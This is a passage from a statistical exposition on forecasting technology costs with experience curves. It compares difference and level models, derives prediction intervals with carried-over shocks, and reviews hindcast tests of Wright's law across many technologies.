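The alternative is to let shocks be permanent. The difference model relates this year's change in log cost to this year's change in log experience:

Y_t = ω·X_t + η_t

The shocks η_t are independent and normal, with standard deviation σ, the residual spread. Adding up the years from the start gives

y_t = y_0 + ω(x_t − x_0) + η_1 + η_2 + … + η_t

The cost therefore never has to return to the original line. If a factory finds a cheaper process, its cost drops and the expected path continues from the new level. The level model would instead predict that next year's cost jumps back up. Permanent shocks seem more natural for technical improvements, and temporary ones for a strike or a brief spike in the price of a raw material. Real costs probably contain both kinds of shock.

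The derivation is shorter than before, because there is no intercept to estimate. Taking differences removes the constant y0. Minimising Σ(Y_t − b·X_t)² over b gives the condition ΣX_t(Y_t − b·X_t) = 0, and so

ω̂ = ΣX_tY_t / ΣX_t²

σ̂² = Σ(Y_t − ω̂·X_t)² / (m − 1)

standard error of ω̂ = σ/√ΣX_t²

Here m is the number of yearly changes, and the divisor is m − 1 because the fit estimates one constant. With normal shocks, maximum likelihood gives the same slope but divides by m instead.

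For the invented series, ΣXY = −0.203 and ΣX² = 0.525, so ω̂ = −0.387, a learning rate of 23.5%. The squared residuals add up to 0.00451. Dividing by 4 and taking the square root gives σ̂ = 0.034, and the standard error of ω̂ is 0.0336/0.725 = 0.046.

The slope is the average of the yearly ratios Y/X, weighted by X². In the example, the ratios are −0.33, −0.46, −0.16, −0.43 and −0.43. The third year, when cost barely fell, pulls the slope towards zero, but it has the least weight because experience grew least in that year.

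The slope's standard error can be large even when the residual spread is small. The figures that Lafond and colleagues publish imply a standard error of about 0.067 for solar's slope. Sodium chlorate has almost the same slope and only about a quarter of solar's residual spread, but its standard error is about 0.12. Its record is much shorter, and its experience grew by only 8% a year, so each year's change in cost gives little information about the effect of a doubling.

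A regression on differences can still be spurious. If experience grows by the same amount r every year, the formula for the slope reduces to the average of Y divided by r, which is the ratio of two trends. For solar the ratio is −0.121/0.318 ≈ −0.38, almost exactly the fitted slope. A falling cost would therefore get a plausible slope against any steadily growing total, including baseball attendance. Lafond and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote. The Reed College regression avoids this problem because it includes a constant, which absorbs the average growth of attendance.

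An analyst could add a constant to the difference model too, but short series contain too little data to estimate it reliably. In the invented series the slope then jumps to −0.85 with a standard error of 0.21, and the constant is +0.15, which implies that cost would rise by 16% a year if production stopped. X varies only between 0.25 and 0.40, far too little to separate the effect of experience from that of time, and the regression leaves open whether experience has any effect.

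### Why the level fit looks more certain

The two fits of the invented series compare as follows:

| | Difference model | Level model |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | −0.387 | −0.370 |
| Learning rate | 23.5% | 22.6% |
| Spread of the shocks | 0.034 | 0.020 |
| Square root of ΣX² or Sxx | 0.725 | 1.346 |
| Standard error of the slope | 0.046 | 0.015 |

The slopes differ by less than half of the larger standard error. The level model's standard error is only a third as large because its residuals are smaller (a factor of about 1.7) and its x values are more widely spread (a factor of about 1.9). The levels of experience run from 0 to 1.6, while the changes are all near 0.3.

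The second factor grows quickly with the length of the record. If experience grows at a steady rate, doubling the number of years doubles ΣX² but multiplies Sxx by about eight. Over a 41-year record like solar's, √Sxx would be about 12 times √ΣX². The level model can then give a tiny standard error even when cost is far from the fitted line.

The extra precision is real only if the shocks are temporary. If they are instead permanent, with a yearly spread of 0.034, a shock in year 2 shifts the costs of years 2 through 5 together, which tilts the whole fitted line. The true standard error of the level slope is then 0.048, about three times the reported 0.015.

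If the shocks are instead temporary and the level model is right, the difference model's slope has a true standard error of about 0.018, far below the 0.046 that its formula reports. So in both cases the two methods estimate the slope about equally well, at least in a series this short, but the wrong model misstates the uncertainty by a factor of about three. The reported standard error is too small if the level model is wrongly used and too large if the difference model is.

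Overconfidence usually does a forecaster more harm than underconfidence, which is a good reason to start from the difference model. Lafond and colleagues also chose it for practical reasons, because they wanted one model for all technologies, a formula for the size of forecast errors, and a method that works on very short data series. Way and colleagues used the same form in their work on investment portfolios, with independent shocks for simplicity.

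In the invented series, the level model's residuals have a Durbin–Watson statistic of 2.8, well above the R² of 0.99, and a lower variance than the difference model's. Both checks favour the level model, the opposite of what Lafond and colleagues usually found, but six data points are far too few to settle the matter. Granger and Newbold advised fitting both models and interpreting the results together, and taking differences whenever a series looks highly correlated from one value to the next.

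### Outliers and errors in x

Least squares and maximum likelihood also give different estimates when the noise isn't normal. Under a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and fatter tails than the normal, the likelihood falls with the absolute size of each residual instead of its square. Maximum likelihood then amounts to least absolute deviations. Breidt, Davis and colleagues (2006) use this estimator for time series in *Pile-up probabilities for the Laplace likelihood estimator*. For a line through the origin, the resulting slope is a weighted median of the yearly ratios. In the invented series it is −0.425, compared with −0.387 from least squares, because the odd third year has much less influence. Least absolute deviations is the better estimator if such years are common, but least squares is better if the noise is normal. Farmer and Lafond found little evidence of fat tails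 in the forecast errors of the technologies they studied, so least squares seems a reasonable default.

Errors in x cause a different problem. Both methods as set out above treat experience as known exactly, although cumulative production often rests on a guess about the early years. Random errors in x stretch the points out sideways without moving them up or down, which flattens the fitted line. With a long record, the fitted slope approaches

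ω · (1 − variance of the errors in x / variance of the recorded x)

Witajewski-Baltvilks, Verdolini and Tavoni (2015), in *Bending the learning curve*, derive this shrinkage factor for a related case, in which installed capacity varies for reasons unconnected with the forces that make a technology cheaper. Their ordinary level fit for solar panels, using US prices from 1990 to 2012, has a slope of −0.161 with a standard error of 0.013. When they replaced recorded capacity with the part of it that energy prices and government policy could predict, the slope steepened to between −0.25 and −0.34, a learning rate of 16% to 21% instead of 11%. The standard errors rose to between 0.06 and 0.11. Part of the gap between the slopes may have a cause other than the flattening, since the procedure is also meant to remove the effect of low prices on demand. Still, the first estimate was clearly far less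 certain than its standard error suggested.

Errors in x shrink the difference slope more than the level slope. Suppose that each recorded x in the invented series is off by about 10%, independently each year. The errors then have a variance of 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the recorded x, so the level slope shrinks by about 3%. A yearly change contains two such errors, with a combined variance of 0.02, while the average of X² is only 0.105, so the difference slope shrinks by about 19%. In practice it should shrink less, because a mistake in a cumulative total carries over into the following years and largely cancels when the analyst subtracts one year from the next.

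### Shocks that carry over

Between permanent and temporary shocks lies a middle ground, in which part of a shock spills over into the following year's change. Lafond and colleagues allow for this with moving-average noise:

Y_t = ω·X_t + u_t + ρ·u_{t−1}

The u_t are independent normal shocks with standard deviation σ_u. If ρ is positive, a shock that lowers cost this year lowers it a bit further next year. The variance of the total noise is σ² = (1 + ρ²)·σ_u², and the correlation between the noise in neighbouring years is ρ/(1 + ρ²).

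The coefficient ρ connects the two models. At ρ = 0 it gives the plain difference model. At ρ = −1, each shock reverses completely the following year, and the noise becomes u_t − u_{t−1}. Differencing the level model, whose shocks last for one year, gives the same noise. Breidt and colleagues make the same point about trends in general. Estimating ρ therefore helps show which model is closer to the truth.

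One reason to expect a positive ρ is that most cost series record yearly averages. Farmer and Lafond note that averaging a random walk produces correlated changes even when the underlying shocks are independent. If the cost moves continuously through the year, the correlation between successive yearly changes is 0.25, which corresponds to ρ ≈ 0.27. Farmer and Lafond fitted the same kind of noise around a time trend and got an average coefficient of 0.27 after dropping eight extreme cases. Yearly averaging could therefore account for all of the typical correlation, although the values for individual technologies vary widely.

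No simple formula gives ρ, so analysts find it by maximum likelihood. For trial values of ω and ρ, they calculate the shocks one at a time from u_t = Y_t − ω·X_t − ρ·u_{t−1} and compute the likelihood of the whole set. They search for the values that make this likelihood largest. The shock before the first year is unknown. The exact likelihood allows for this, while the simpler conditional likelihood fixes the starting value. Honda and Kurosawa (2021) note that analysts sometimes choose the simpler method because the exact one is complicated, and that the estimates are biased in small samples.

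In short series, the estimate of ρ can land exactly on 1 or −1 even when the true value lies elsewhere, a problem statisticians call pile-up. With normal noise, ρ and 1/ρ fit the data equally well once σ_u is adjusted, so the likelihood is always flat at ρ = 1 and ρ = −1, and either point can be its maximum. Cryer and Ledolter (1981), in *Small-sample properties of the maximum likelihood estimator*, explain why small-sample estimates bunch at these values. Dejong and Whiteman, in *Estimating moving average parameters*, warn that an analyst may see such an estimate and wrongly conclude that differencing was a mistake. They found no pile-up in a Bayesian analysis, which produces a whole distribution for the coefficient instead of a single best value.

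For the invented series, for example, the exact likelihood is highest at ρ = −1, where the slope is −0.370 and the fit is again the level model. But the likelihood there is only about five times as high as at ρ = 0, which is weak evidence from five yearly changes.

Lafond and colleagues estimated ρ for 51 technologies. Nine of the estimates were at or very near −1 or +1, including phenol and beer at −1 and ammonia at +1. The researchers treated these nine as possible signs of a misspecified model, left them out, and averaged the rest to get ρ = 0.19. They used this value for every technology because most of the individual series are too short to give a reliable estimate, though they acknowledge that the true value probably differs between technologies. They kept the simple least-squares formula for the slope and used ρ only to calculate forecast uncertainty. Positively correlated shocks add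 up to more than independent ones, and with ρ = 0.19 the true standard error of the slope is up to 17% larger than the formula σ/√ΣX² gives.

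## How is a prediction interval derived?

The confidence interval that statistical software reports for the slope covers only part of the forecast's uncertainty. For the invented five-year series, the difference model gave a slope of −0.387 with a standard error of 0.046. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.515 to −0.258, or learning rates of 30% to 16%. If log experience grows by another 0.30 a year for five years, 1.5 in all, the two ends of the interval put the cost at 0.46 and 0.68 of today's.

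That range is too narrow for a forecast, because it leaves out everything other than experience that will move the cost in those five years. Chatfield (1998), in *Prediction Intervals*, explains that a confidence interval is for an unknown constant, while a prediction interval is for a future value that is still random at the time of the forecast. More data can shrink a confidence interval almost to nothing, but future shocks set a minimum width for a prediction interval.

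### The forecast error, step by step

Let today be year m, the last year of the record, and let D be the total growth in log experience over the next τ years:

D = X_{m+1} + X_{m+2} + … + X_{m+τ}

For now, D is known. Under the difference model, the log cost in τ years will be today's log cost, plus the effect of the added experience, plus all the shocks along the way:

y_{m+τ} = y_m + ω·D + (η_{m+1} + … + η_{m+τ})

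The forecaster doesn't know ω or the future shocks. The best available forecast uses the estimated slope and sets the shocks to zero, their average:

ŷ_{m+τ} = y_m + ω̂·D

Subtracting the forecast from the actual value removes y_m and leaves the forecast error:

error = (ω − ω̂)·D + (η_{m+1} + … + η_{m+τ})

The first part is the error in the slope multiplied by the distance of the extrapolation, measured in log experience. The second is the sum of the future shocks. The slope error depends only on past shocks, since

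ω̂ − ω = ΣX_tη_t / ΣX_t²

where both sums run over the m past years. The two parts are therefore independent, and their variances add. The variance of ω̂ is σ²/ΣX_t², so the slope part contributes σ²·D²/ΣX_t². Each future shock contributes σ², which makes τσ² for all of them. The result is the formula that Lafond and colleagues use:

variance of the forecast error = σ²·[τ + D²/ΣX_t²]

For the invented series, σ̂ is 0.0336 and ΣX_t² is 0.525. Five years ahead, with D = 1.5, the bracket is

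5 + 1.5²/0.525 = 5 + 4.29 = 9.29

The standard deviation of the forecast error is 0.0336·√9.29 = 0.102. Nearly half of the variance comes from the slope. Multiplying the one-year variance by five would give a standard deviation of 0.075, but Chatfield warns against using this shortcut as a general rule.

The shock term grows with time, whatever happens to production. If production stopped today, D would be zero, so the forecast would be a flat cost and the slope's uncertainty would not matter, but the 95% interval after five years would still run from 0.81 to 1.23 times today's cost. The slope term grows with the square of the added experience. If log experience grew by 0.60 a year, twice the assumed rate, the forecast after five years would be 0.31 times today's cost, with an interval of 0.20 to 0.49, and the slope term would account for more than three-quarters of the variance. Growth of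 0.30 a year for ten years leads to the same experience and the same forecast, and the five extra years of shocks widen the interval only slightly, to 0.19 to 0.51.

Every interval of this kind depends on an assumed path of future experience, which is itself uncertain. For example, *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues, 2026) gives a 90% interval of 18 to 290 petawatt-hours for the electricity solar panels will supply in 2050, with an upper end 16 times the lower end.

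### Steady growth

If experience grows by the same amount r every year, both before and after today, then D = rτ and ΣX_t² = m·r². The growth rate cancels:

D²/ΣX_t² = r²τ²/(m·r²) = τ²/m

and the variance becomes

σ²·[τ + τ²/m]

This is also the variance for the time trend, except that σ then stands for the spread of yearly cost changes around their average.

In the simple form, the slope term equals the shock term when τ = m, that is, when the forecast horizon is as long as the data record. For solar modules, with 40 yearly changes, a ten-year forecast has a bracket of 10 + 2.5, so the shock term dominates. With only five yearly changes, the bracket would be 10 + 20, and the slope term would dominate. The width of the interval grows with the square root of τ at short horizons and almost in proportion to τ at long ones.

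Uneven growth in the past helps. The slope term then shrinks by the factor

r²/(r² + σ_x²)

where r is now the average yearly growth in log experience, σ_x is its standard deviation, and future growth continues at the average rate. For wind turbines, the estimates of Lafond and colleagues are r = 0.357 and σ_x = 0.337, so the slope term is only about half as large as under steady growth. For solar modules it is about 15% smaller. Most products have much smoother experience. The reason is partly mechanical, because adding up production over many years smooths out the jumps. If production grows at a rate g with random fluctuations of standard deviation σ_q, Lafond and colleagues show that the variance of experience growth is roughly σ_q²·tanh(g/2). At g = 0.10, that is a twentieth of the variance of production growth.

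### Why the multiplier isn't 1.96

If σ were known, the forecast error would be normal, and the 95% interval would extend 1.96 standard deviations on each side of the forecast. But σ is estimated, and with few data the estimate may be far off. When σ̂ is too small, the interval is too narrow, and the occasional σ̂ that is too large doesn't compensate for this.

Two facts give the correction. The forecast error divided by σ·√[τ + D²/ΣX_t²] is a standard normal variable. The ratio (m − 1)·σ̂²/σ² follows a chi-square distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom. When the two are independent, replacing σ with σ̂ in the first turns it into a variable with a Student's t distribution, also with m − 1 degrees of freedom:

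error / (σ̂·√[τ + D²/ΣX_t²]) ~ t(m − 1)

The t distribution has fatter tails than the normal, especially with few degrees of freedom. With five yearly changes, the 95% multiplier is 2.78, and an interval that used the normal multiplier of 1.96 would contain the actual cost only about 88% of the time. With ten changes the multiplier is 2.26, and with 40 it is 2.02.

For the invented series, the interval extends 2.78·0.102 = 0.284 on each side of the forecast in log cost. The forecast itself is −0.387·1.5 = −0.580. Converting back from logs:

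- lower limit: e^(−0.864) = 0.42
- centre: e^(−0.580) = 0.56
- upper limit: e^(−0.296) = 0.74

A cost of $1.00 today should therefore be between $0.42 and $0.74 in five years, with 95% probability if the model is right. These limits come from dividing and multiplying the centre by 1.33, so the interval isn't symmetric in dollars.

Chatfield thinks that using the t distribution instead of the normal matters little except for series with fewer than about 20 observations, and that short series usually have worse problems, such as a badly chosen model. But most of the records in the Performance Curve Database are that short, and with only five changes the t distribution widens the interval by 42%, which is hard to justify ignoring.

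With independent normal shocks, the t distribution is exact for any m, because the estimated slope, the residuals and the future shocks are all independent of one another. It becomes an approximation when shocks carry over from one year to the next. σ̂ is then no longer independent of the forecast error, and it tends to be too small because a run of similar shocks looks like a steeper or shallower slope. Farmer and Lafond tested the approximation on 5,000 simulated series with strongly correlated shocks (a moving-average coefficient of 0.6). It was excellent with more than 30 yearly changes, reasonable with more than 15, and less accurate below that. In a record like the invented one, shocks with that coefficient would make σ̂² about 17% too small on average.

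Fat-tailed shocks seem to matter less at long horizons. In another of Farmer and Lafond's simulations, these shocks increased forecast errors mainly in the first few years. As more shocks add up, their total gets closer to a normal distribution.

### The interval from the level model

The level model needs a different formula, because each shock affects only its own year. The future cost is a point on the true line plus a single shock, however far ahead it lies. The forecast is a point on the fitted line. The error therefore consists of one new shock, the error in the height of the line, and the error in its slope:

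variance of the forecast error = σ_L²·[1 + 1/n + (x* − x̄)²/Sxx]

Here x* is the log of future experience and n is the number of years in the record. The last term is the slope's variance multiplied by the squared distance of x* from the mean log experience, because an error in the slope rotates the fitted line around the point of averages.

In the invented series, σ̂_L is 0.0203, x̄ is 0.792 and Sxx is 1.812. Five years ahead, x* = 1.6 + 1.5 = 3.1, and the bracket is 1 + 0.17 + 2.94 = 4.11. The standard deviation is 0.0203·√4.11 = 0.041, and with n − 2 = 4 degrees of freedom the multiplier is again 2.78. The forecasts compare as follows, as shares of today's cost, with experience growing by 0.30 a year:

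| Years ahead | Difference model: centre | Difference model: 95% interval | Level model: centre | Level model: 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.81 to 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.84 to 0.98 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.42 to 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.52 to 0.65 |
| 10 | 0.31 | 0.19 to 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.28 to 0.40 |

The centres differ because the level model's slope is a little shallower and its forecast starts from the line instead of from today's cost, which is about 1% below the line.

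The intervals differ only because the level model assumes that shocks are temporary, while the difference model assumes that they are permanent. Both models also assume that shocks are normally distributed, that the slope and spread stay constant, and that the path of future experience is known.

The contrast is sharper when the coefficients are treated as known, as in the university teaching note *The Stark Difference Between the Prediction Intervals of Deterministic Trend Models*. The interval then has the same width at every horizon if shocks are temporary, but widens with the square root of the horizon if they accumulate. According to the note, most economists find the constant width too optimistic because actual values fall outside the interval much more than 5% of the time.

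Estimating the coefficients makes this contrast less clear. Sampson (1991) showed in *The Effect of Parameter Uncertainty on Forecast Variances and Confidence Intervals* that the forecast variance of both models then grows with the square of the horizon. Clements and Hendry (2000) point out in *Forecasting with Difference-stationary and Trend-stationary Models* that this holds only if the length of the record stays fixed while the horizon grows. If the record also lengthens, however slowly, the variance of the difference model eventually becomes far larger than that of the level model.

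They also ask what happens when a forecaster fits the wrong one of the two models. This comparison is more useful because any given series follows at most one of them. They work with time trends, but their results carry over to experience curves when experience grows steadily. In one simulation, with 100 observations per series, they fitted a level model to data with permanent shocks, and the reported standard error of the growth rate was about a twelfth of the true one. When they fitted a difference model to data with temporary shocks, the reported standard error was about ten times too large.

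Using the wrong model also makes forecasts less accurate, and one mistake is much worse than the other. With 100 observations, the formulas imply that using the difference model on data with temporary shocks roughly doubles the average squared forecast error. Using the level model on data with permanent shocks multiplies it by about 14 one year ahead and by nearly 4 five years ahead. Most of the level model's extra error arises because its forecast starts from the fitted line when the series has moved away from it.

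The same exercise on the invented series gives smaller numbers because the record is short. If its shocks are permanent, with a yearly spread of 0.034, the level model's five-year forecast has a true standard deviation of 0.107, whereas its formula gives 0.041. In that case, an interval as narrow as 0.52 to 0.65 would contain the actual cost only about 71% of the time. If the shocks are temporary, the difference model's interval is about twice as wide as it needs to be.

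Neither interval includes the chance that the forecaster picked the wrong model, which can be the largest source of uncertainty. Chatfield describes Draper's comparison of ten econometric models of the oil price, all fitted to data up to 1980. Their forecasts for 1990 often disagreed widely, and none of the ten intervals contained the actual price. Draper estimated that a single model's interval accounted for only about 20% of the total uncertainty.

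### Adding the shocks that carry over

The difference model's formula treats shocks in neighbouring years as independent, although the data suggest a mild positive correlation, with ρ at about 0.19.

To allow for this, Lafond and colleagues keep the forecast as it is and recalculate its error. Define a weight for each past year:

H_t = −X_t·D/ΣX_t²

The forecast error from before is then the sum of the past shocks multiplied by these weights, plus the sum of the future shocks. Now replace each shock η_t with u_t + ρu_{t−1}, where the u_t are independent with variance σ_u² = σ²/(1 + ρ²). Most of the u_t appear twice, once in their own year and once in the next, so the terms need regrouping. The multipliers are:

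- ρH_1 for the shock just before the record begins
- H_t + ρH_{t+1} for each past year except the last
- H_m + ρ for the last year of the record
- 1 + ρ for each future year except the last
- 1 for the final year of the forecast

Squaring these, adding them up and multiplying by σ_u² gives the variance:

σ_u²·[ρ²H_1² + Σ(H_t + ρH_{t+1})² + (H_m + ρ)² + (τ − 1)(1 + ρ)² + 1]

The sum runs over the past years from 1 to m − 1. Lafond and colleagues print the formula twice, and the second version, in their solar forecast, has ρ² inside the sum where the derivation gives ρ. The ρ² looks like a misprint.

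If both the record and the horizon are long and growth is steady, all this reduces to one extra factor:

variance ≈ σ²·[(1 + ρ)²/(1 + ρ²)]·[τ + τ²/m]

At ρ = 0.19 the factor is 1.416/1.036 ≈ 1.37, which makes the interval about 17% wider on a log scale. Lafond and colleagues found that the short formula gives almost the same interval as the long one for solar modules.

The short formula works less well on short records. For the invented series, the full formula raises the five-year variance by a factor of 1.26, and the interval widens from 0.42–0.74 to 0.41–0.77. One year ahead the factor is 0.99, so the correction makes practically no difference, while the short formula would overstate the variance by more than a third. The correction is so small because the last shock in the record carries over into next year's cost but also pulls the estimated slope in the same direction, so the forecast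 already includes some of the carry-over.

The choice of ρ matters more than the choice of formula. Lafond and colleagues also tried to infer ρ from the size of past forecast errors and got values around 0.4, which would raise the factor to 1.69. The factor reaches its maximum of 2 at ρ = 1. At ρ = −1, which corresponds to the level model, the factor is zero, and the full formula gives only a small variance that grows slowly with the horizon.

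### The centre is a median

The centre of the interval, e^ŷ, is the forecast of the median cost, which the actual cost is equally likely to exceed or fall short of. The forecast distribution of log cost is symmetric, so its median and mean are the same. Converting from logs preserves the median because it doesn't change the order of the outcomes. It preserves the interval's coverage for the same reason. As Chatfield notes, if a 95% interval for log cost has the right coverage, so does the interval between the antilogs of its limits.

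The mean is different. Suppose that log cost is equally likely to end up 0.5 above or 0.5 below the forecast. The cost will then be either 1.65 or 0.61 times the median, and the average of the two is 1.13. Overshooting adds more dollars than undershooting saves. If log cost is normal with mean ŷ and variance V, cost follows a lognormal distribution, with

median = e^ŷ

mean = e^(ŷ + V/2)

For the invented series, V is 0.0105 after five years, and the mean is about 0.5% above the median. For solar modules ten years ahead, with experience growing at its past rate, V is about 0.26 and the mean is 14% above the median. For DRAM, whose residual spread is 0.38, the mean ten-year forecast is about two and a half times the median. A buyer who wants the typical outcome should use the median, but one who has to budget for a fixed number of units, and can offset a loss in one case with a gain in another,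 needs the mean.

Farmer and Lafond forecast the median, partly because it doesn't require an estimate of the variance. They also note that the mean grows without limit at long horizons. The slope term in V increases with τ², while the fall in log cost increases only with τ, so V/2 eventually outweighs that fall. For a technology with solar's slope, growth and spread but only five yearly changes on record, the median forecast falls forever, while the mean forecast falls for about 26 years and then rises. The data leave open a small chance that costs are rising exponentially, and at long enough horizons that possibility dominates the average. With Student's t in place of the normal distribution, the mean is infinite at every horizon, because the tails of the t distribution shrink too slowly to offset the exponential. These results don't describe a real technology, but they are a good reason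 to avoid mean forecasts from short records.

Van Garderen (2005), in *Forecasting Growth and Levels in Loglinear Unit Root Models*, comes at the mean from another side, and part of his correction has the opposite sign. He asks for an estimate of the mean ratio of future to current cost that would be right on average if the forecaster could repeat the whole exercise on many samples. Future shocks raise the true mean, as above, so the estimate needs an addition of τσ²/2 in the exponent. But the estimated slope varies from sample to sample, and taking the antilog of ω̂·D turns that variation into an upward bias, so the estimate also needs a subtraction. The approximately unbiased estimate is

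e^(ω̂·D + ½σ̂²·[τ − D²/ΣX_t²])

The slope term has a minus sign here but a plus sign in the mean of the forecast distribution. The signs differ because van Garderen treats the true slope as one fixed number and corrects the estimate of it, while that mean averages over all the slopes consistent with the data. In the invented series the bracket is 5 − 4.29 = 0.71, and the correction is less than 0.05 per cent. Under steady growth, the correction is zero when the horizon equals the length of the record. Van Garderen also finds that the plain antilog, with no correction, sometimes has a smaller average squared error than the corrected versions.

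## How accurate have such forecasts been on past data?

The formula for prediction intervals guarantees their stated coverage only when costs follow the difference model exactly, and real costs don't. Researchers test the method on old data so they don't have to wait twenty years to see how a forecast turned out.

### How a hindcast works

In a hindcast, a researcher picks a starting year in the past, fits the model only to data up to that year, and compares its forecasts for the following years with what happened. The researcher then moves the starting year forward and repeats the exercise. This is a harder test than fitting past data well, because adding constants to a formula never worsens its fit to the old data but may worsen its forecasts. If each fit uses six years of data, even a 15-year record allows nine starting years and 45 forecasts, from one to nine years ahead.

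Most records are too short to judge a method on their own, so researchers pool the errors from many technologies. The raw errors aren't comparable, because missing log cost by 0.30 on a five-year forecast is good for DRAM but very poor for milk. Farmer and Lafond divide each error by the spread, estimated from the same few years used to make the forecast, and by the square root of the horizon term in the variance formula. For a five-year forecast based on five yearly changes, with steady growth, that term is 5 + 25/5 = 10. The normalised error is then 0.30/(0.38·√10) ≈ 0.25 for DRAM, which has a spread of 0.38, and 4.1 for milk, which has a spread of 0.023. If the model is right, the normalised errors of all technologies at all horizons follow one distribution, here Student's t with four degrees of freedom.

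The probability integral transform makes this easy to check by replacing each normalised error with its percentile in the predicted distribution. If both costs came out above the forecast, the DRAM error is at the 59th percentile and the milk error is above the 99th. The percentiles spread evenly from 0 to 100 when the intervals have the right width, but too many fall near 0 and 100 when the intervals are too narrow.

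Even a correct model would give a slightly uneven spread of errors, because the number of records is limited and the forecasts overlap. Two ten-year forecasts that start a year apart share nine years of shocks, so a large shock in one year can affect many forecasts. To allow for this, researchers use the model to simulate many sets of artificial records, called surrogate data, with the same lengths, trends and spreads as the real ones, and run the same hindcast on each set. If the real errors fall within the range of the simulated ones, the data are compatible with the model.

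### Early tests on aircraft and energy

The first serious test came from military work. In 1948 the economist Armen Alchian needed cost estimates for alternative weapon systems, and he saw from airframe production data that an estimate based only on the rate of output would leave out an important variable, the number of units made. He finished his study for the RAND Corporation by 1949, but because it relied on classified data, the public version, Alchian (1963), *Reliability of Progress Curves in Airframe Production*, came out 14 years later.

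*Projecting Future Costs with Improvement Curves* (Johnstone, 2022) quotes work by Fox and colleagues on using early production lots to predict the labour hours of later lots. The errors were about 25% in either direction under the best conditions, with a nearly identical product, one factory, large lots and no breaks or design changes. At a learning rate of 20%, a 25% overrun cancels the saving from a doubling of cumulative production, since 1/0.8 = 1.25. Johnstone's main explanation for the errors is that the line often bends over a product's life.

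Alberth (2007), in *Forecasting technology costs via the Learning Curve*, tested industry-wide curves for 12 technologies, including nuclear plants, gas turbines, solar modules, memory chips, Brazilian ethanol and the Ford Model T. Starting with two data points, he fitted a line to the price levels and forecast the price after one to six further doublings, then added a data point and repeated the process. This produced up to 130 forecasts for one doubling ahead, usually two to six years. The log errors were symmetric, and their average was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Only four technologies had records long enough for six doublings, and their average error at that distance was about 0.07 in base-2 logs, or 5%. For comparison, a technology with a 20% learning rate loses about three-quarters of its cost over six doublings.

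Forecast errors can average near zero even when individual forecasts are far too high or too low. For combined-cycle gas plants, the six forecasts made two doublings ahead had errors from 18% under to 10% over. The cost of electricity from these plants fell by about 22% over nearly four doublings, so the largest error was almost as big as the whole cost decline.

Alberth also found that converting the forecasts from logs back into money biased them, because the centre of the converted forecast is the median cost, which is lower than the average. Treating it as the average overstates the savings, and in Alberth's data the overstatement grew with the forecast horizon.

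Forecasts of the learning investment, the extra money that buyers must spend before a technology can compete, were much worse. For Brazilian ethanol, buyers had already made about 70% of this investment before the forecast came within a factor of ten of the correct total. The forecasts for gas plants were also sometimes wrong by a factor of ten or more. The break-even point is very sensitive to the slope, especially for technologies with low learning rates, so a curve can forecast the next decade's price tolerably well and still be nearly useless for estimating the learning investment. At a learning rate of 10%, halving the cost takes a 95-fold increase in experience, while at 8% it takes an increase of almost 320-fold.

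Giving recent years more weight generally reduced the bias of Alberth's forecasts but increased the scatter of the errors. Forecasts that used more data were also less biased, but the standard deviation of their log errors was about 50% higher. He considered the second result inconclusive because it depended heavily on which data sets he included.

### Six laws on 62 technologies

With only 12 technologies, a few unusual histories can determine the result. Nagy and colleagues used 62 to compare six formulas. Three were Wright's law, Wright's law with a one-year lag, and the time trend. A fourth, due to Goddard, makes cost depend on the current year's output, so that it falls only through economies of scale. The other two add a variable to the cumulative production in Wright's law. Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen's formula adds annual production, and Nordhaus's adds time.

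Nagy and colleagues (2013) fitted each formula to cost levels, using all the data before the starting year. They analysed the square root of the log error because it grew almost linearly with the forecast horizon. It started large and rose by about 0.025 a year, reported in the paper's abstract as 2.5% a year. For household solar electricity, this error model implies that a forecast will typically be off by a factor of two after 11 years and about five after 21. The initial error is large partly because these forecasts start from the fitted line instead of the latest cost. Farmer and Lafond found that starting from the latest cost gave more accurate forecasts, especially over short horizons.

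Wright's law made the most accurate forecasts, by a narrow margin. In a statistical comparison of how fast the errors grew, the time trend was borderline significantly worse. Goddard's formula did worse at short horizons, and the Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen formula did worse at long ones. Nordhaus's formula fitted the past well, but its forecast errors were so large and erratic that the researchers dropped it from the comparison. They interpret this as overfitting, because the past data can hardly separate the effect of experience from that of time.

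Forecast error varied about ten times as much from one technology to another as from one law to another, so the choice between Wright's law and a time trend is usually a minor source of error. The most predictable products included beer, sodium, refined cane sugar and aluminium, whose costs changed slowly.

### Are the intervals wide enough?

Nagy and colleagues ranked point forecasts and measured their typical errors, but did not derive those errors from a model of how costs change. Farmer and Lafond derived typical errors from such a model, using the time trend in its difference form. They fitted it to five yearly changes at a time in 53 technologies, which gave 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead.

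The errors grew with the forecast horizon at about the rate the formula predicts, but the average squared error was about twice what the formula gives if shocks in neighbouring years are independent. A nominal 95% interval based on that assumption would have contained the actual cost only about 88% of the time.

Letting shocks carry over from one year to the next widens the forecast intervals, so Farmer and Lafond looked for the moving-average coefficient that would match the forecast errors. They found 0.63, far above the weighted average of 0.25 from the individual cost series. Simulated data sets with a coefficient of 0.63 had errors like the real ones, while the test rejected 0.25 at the 1% level or close to it. The agreement at 0.63 is partly built in, because they chose the value to fit these same errors, but it matched them at 20 different horizons, which a single value was not guaranteed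 to do. The gap between 0.25 and 0.63 suggests that the coefficient also reflects other things that make forecasts worse, perhaps including changes in the underlying rate of progress. Farmer and Lafond leave open whether their model is correctly specified.

They also found that as they increased the number of yearly changes in each fit from 4 to 16, the errors shrank roughly as the formula predicts for a process whose trend and spread stay constant. If old data had quickly become irrelevant, the shorter windows would have done better. This is a reason to use the whole record in real forecasts unless there is a specific reason to discard part of it. It also means that the tests with five changes make the method look less accurate than it would be with 20 or 30.

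The forecasts had no detectable bias up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, technologies tended to improve slightly more slowly than forecast, although far fewer records are long enough to show this.

Lafond and colleagues repeated the exercise for the experience curve, with 51 technologies, the same windows of five changes and the same limit of 20 years. This time the average coefficient from the individual series, 0.19, was enough to make the simulations compatible with both the size and the distribution of the errors. Coefficients inferred from the errors themselves were again higher, and they varied with the window length and the horizon. The researchers take this as a sign that the model is somewhat misspecified or that the process changes over time.

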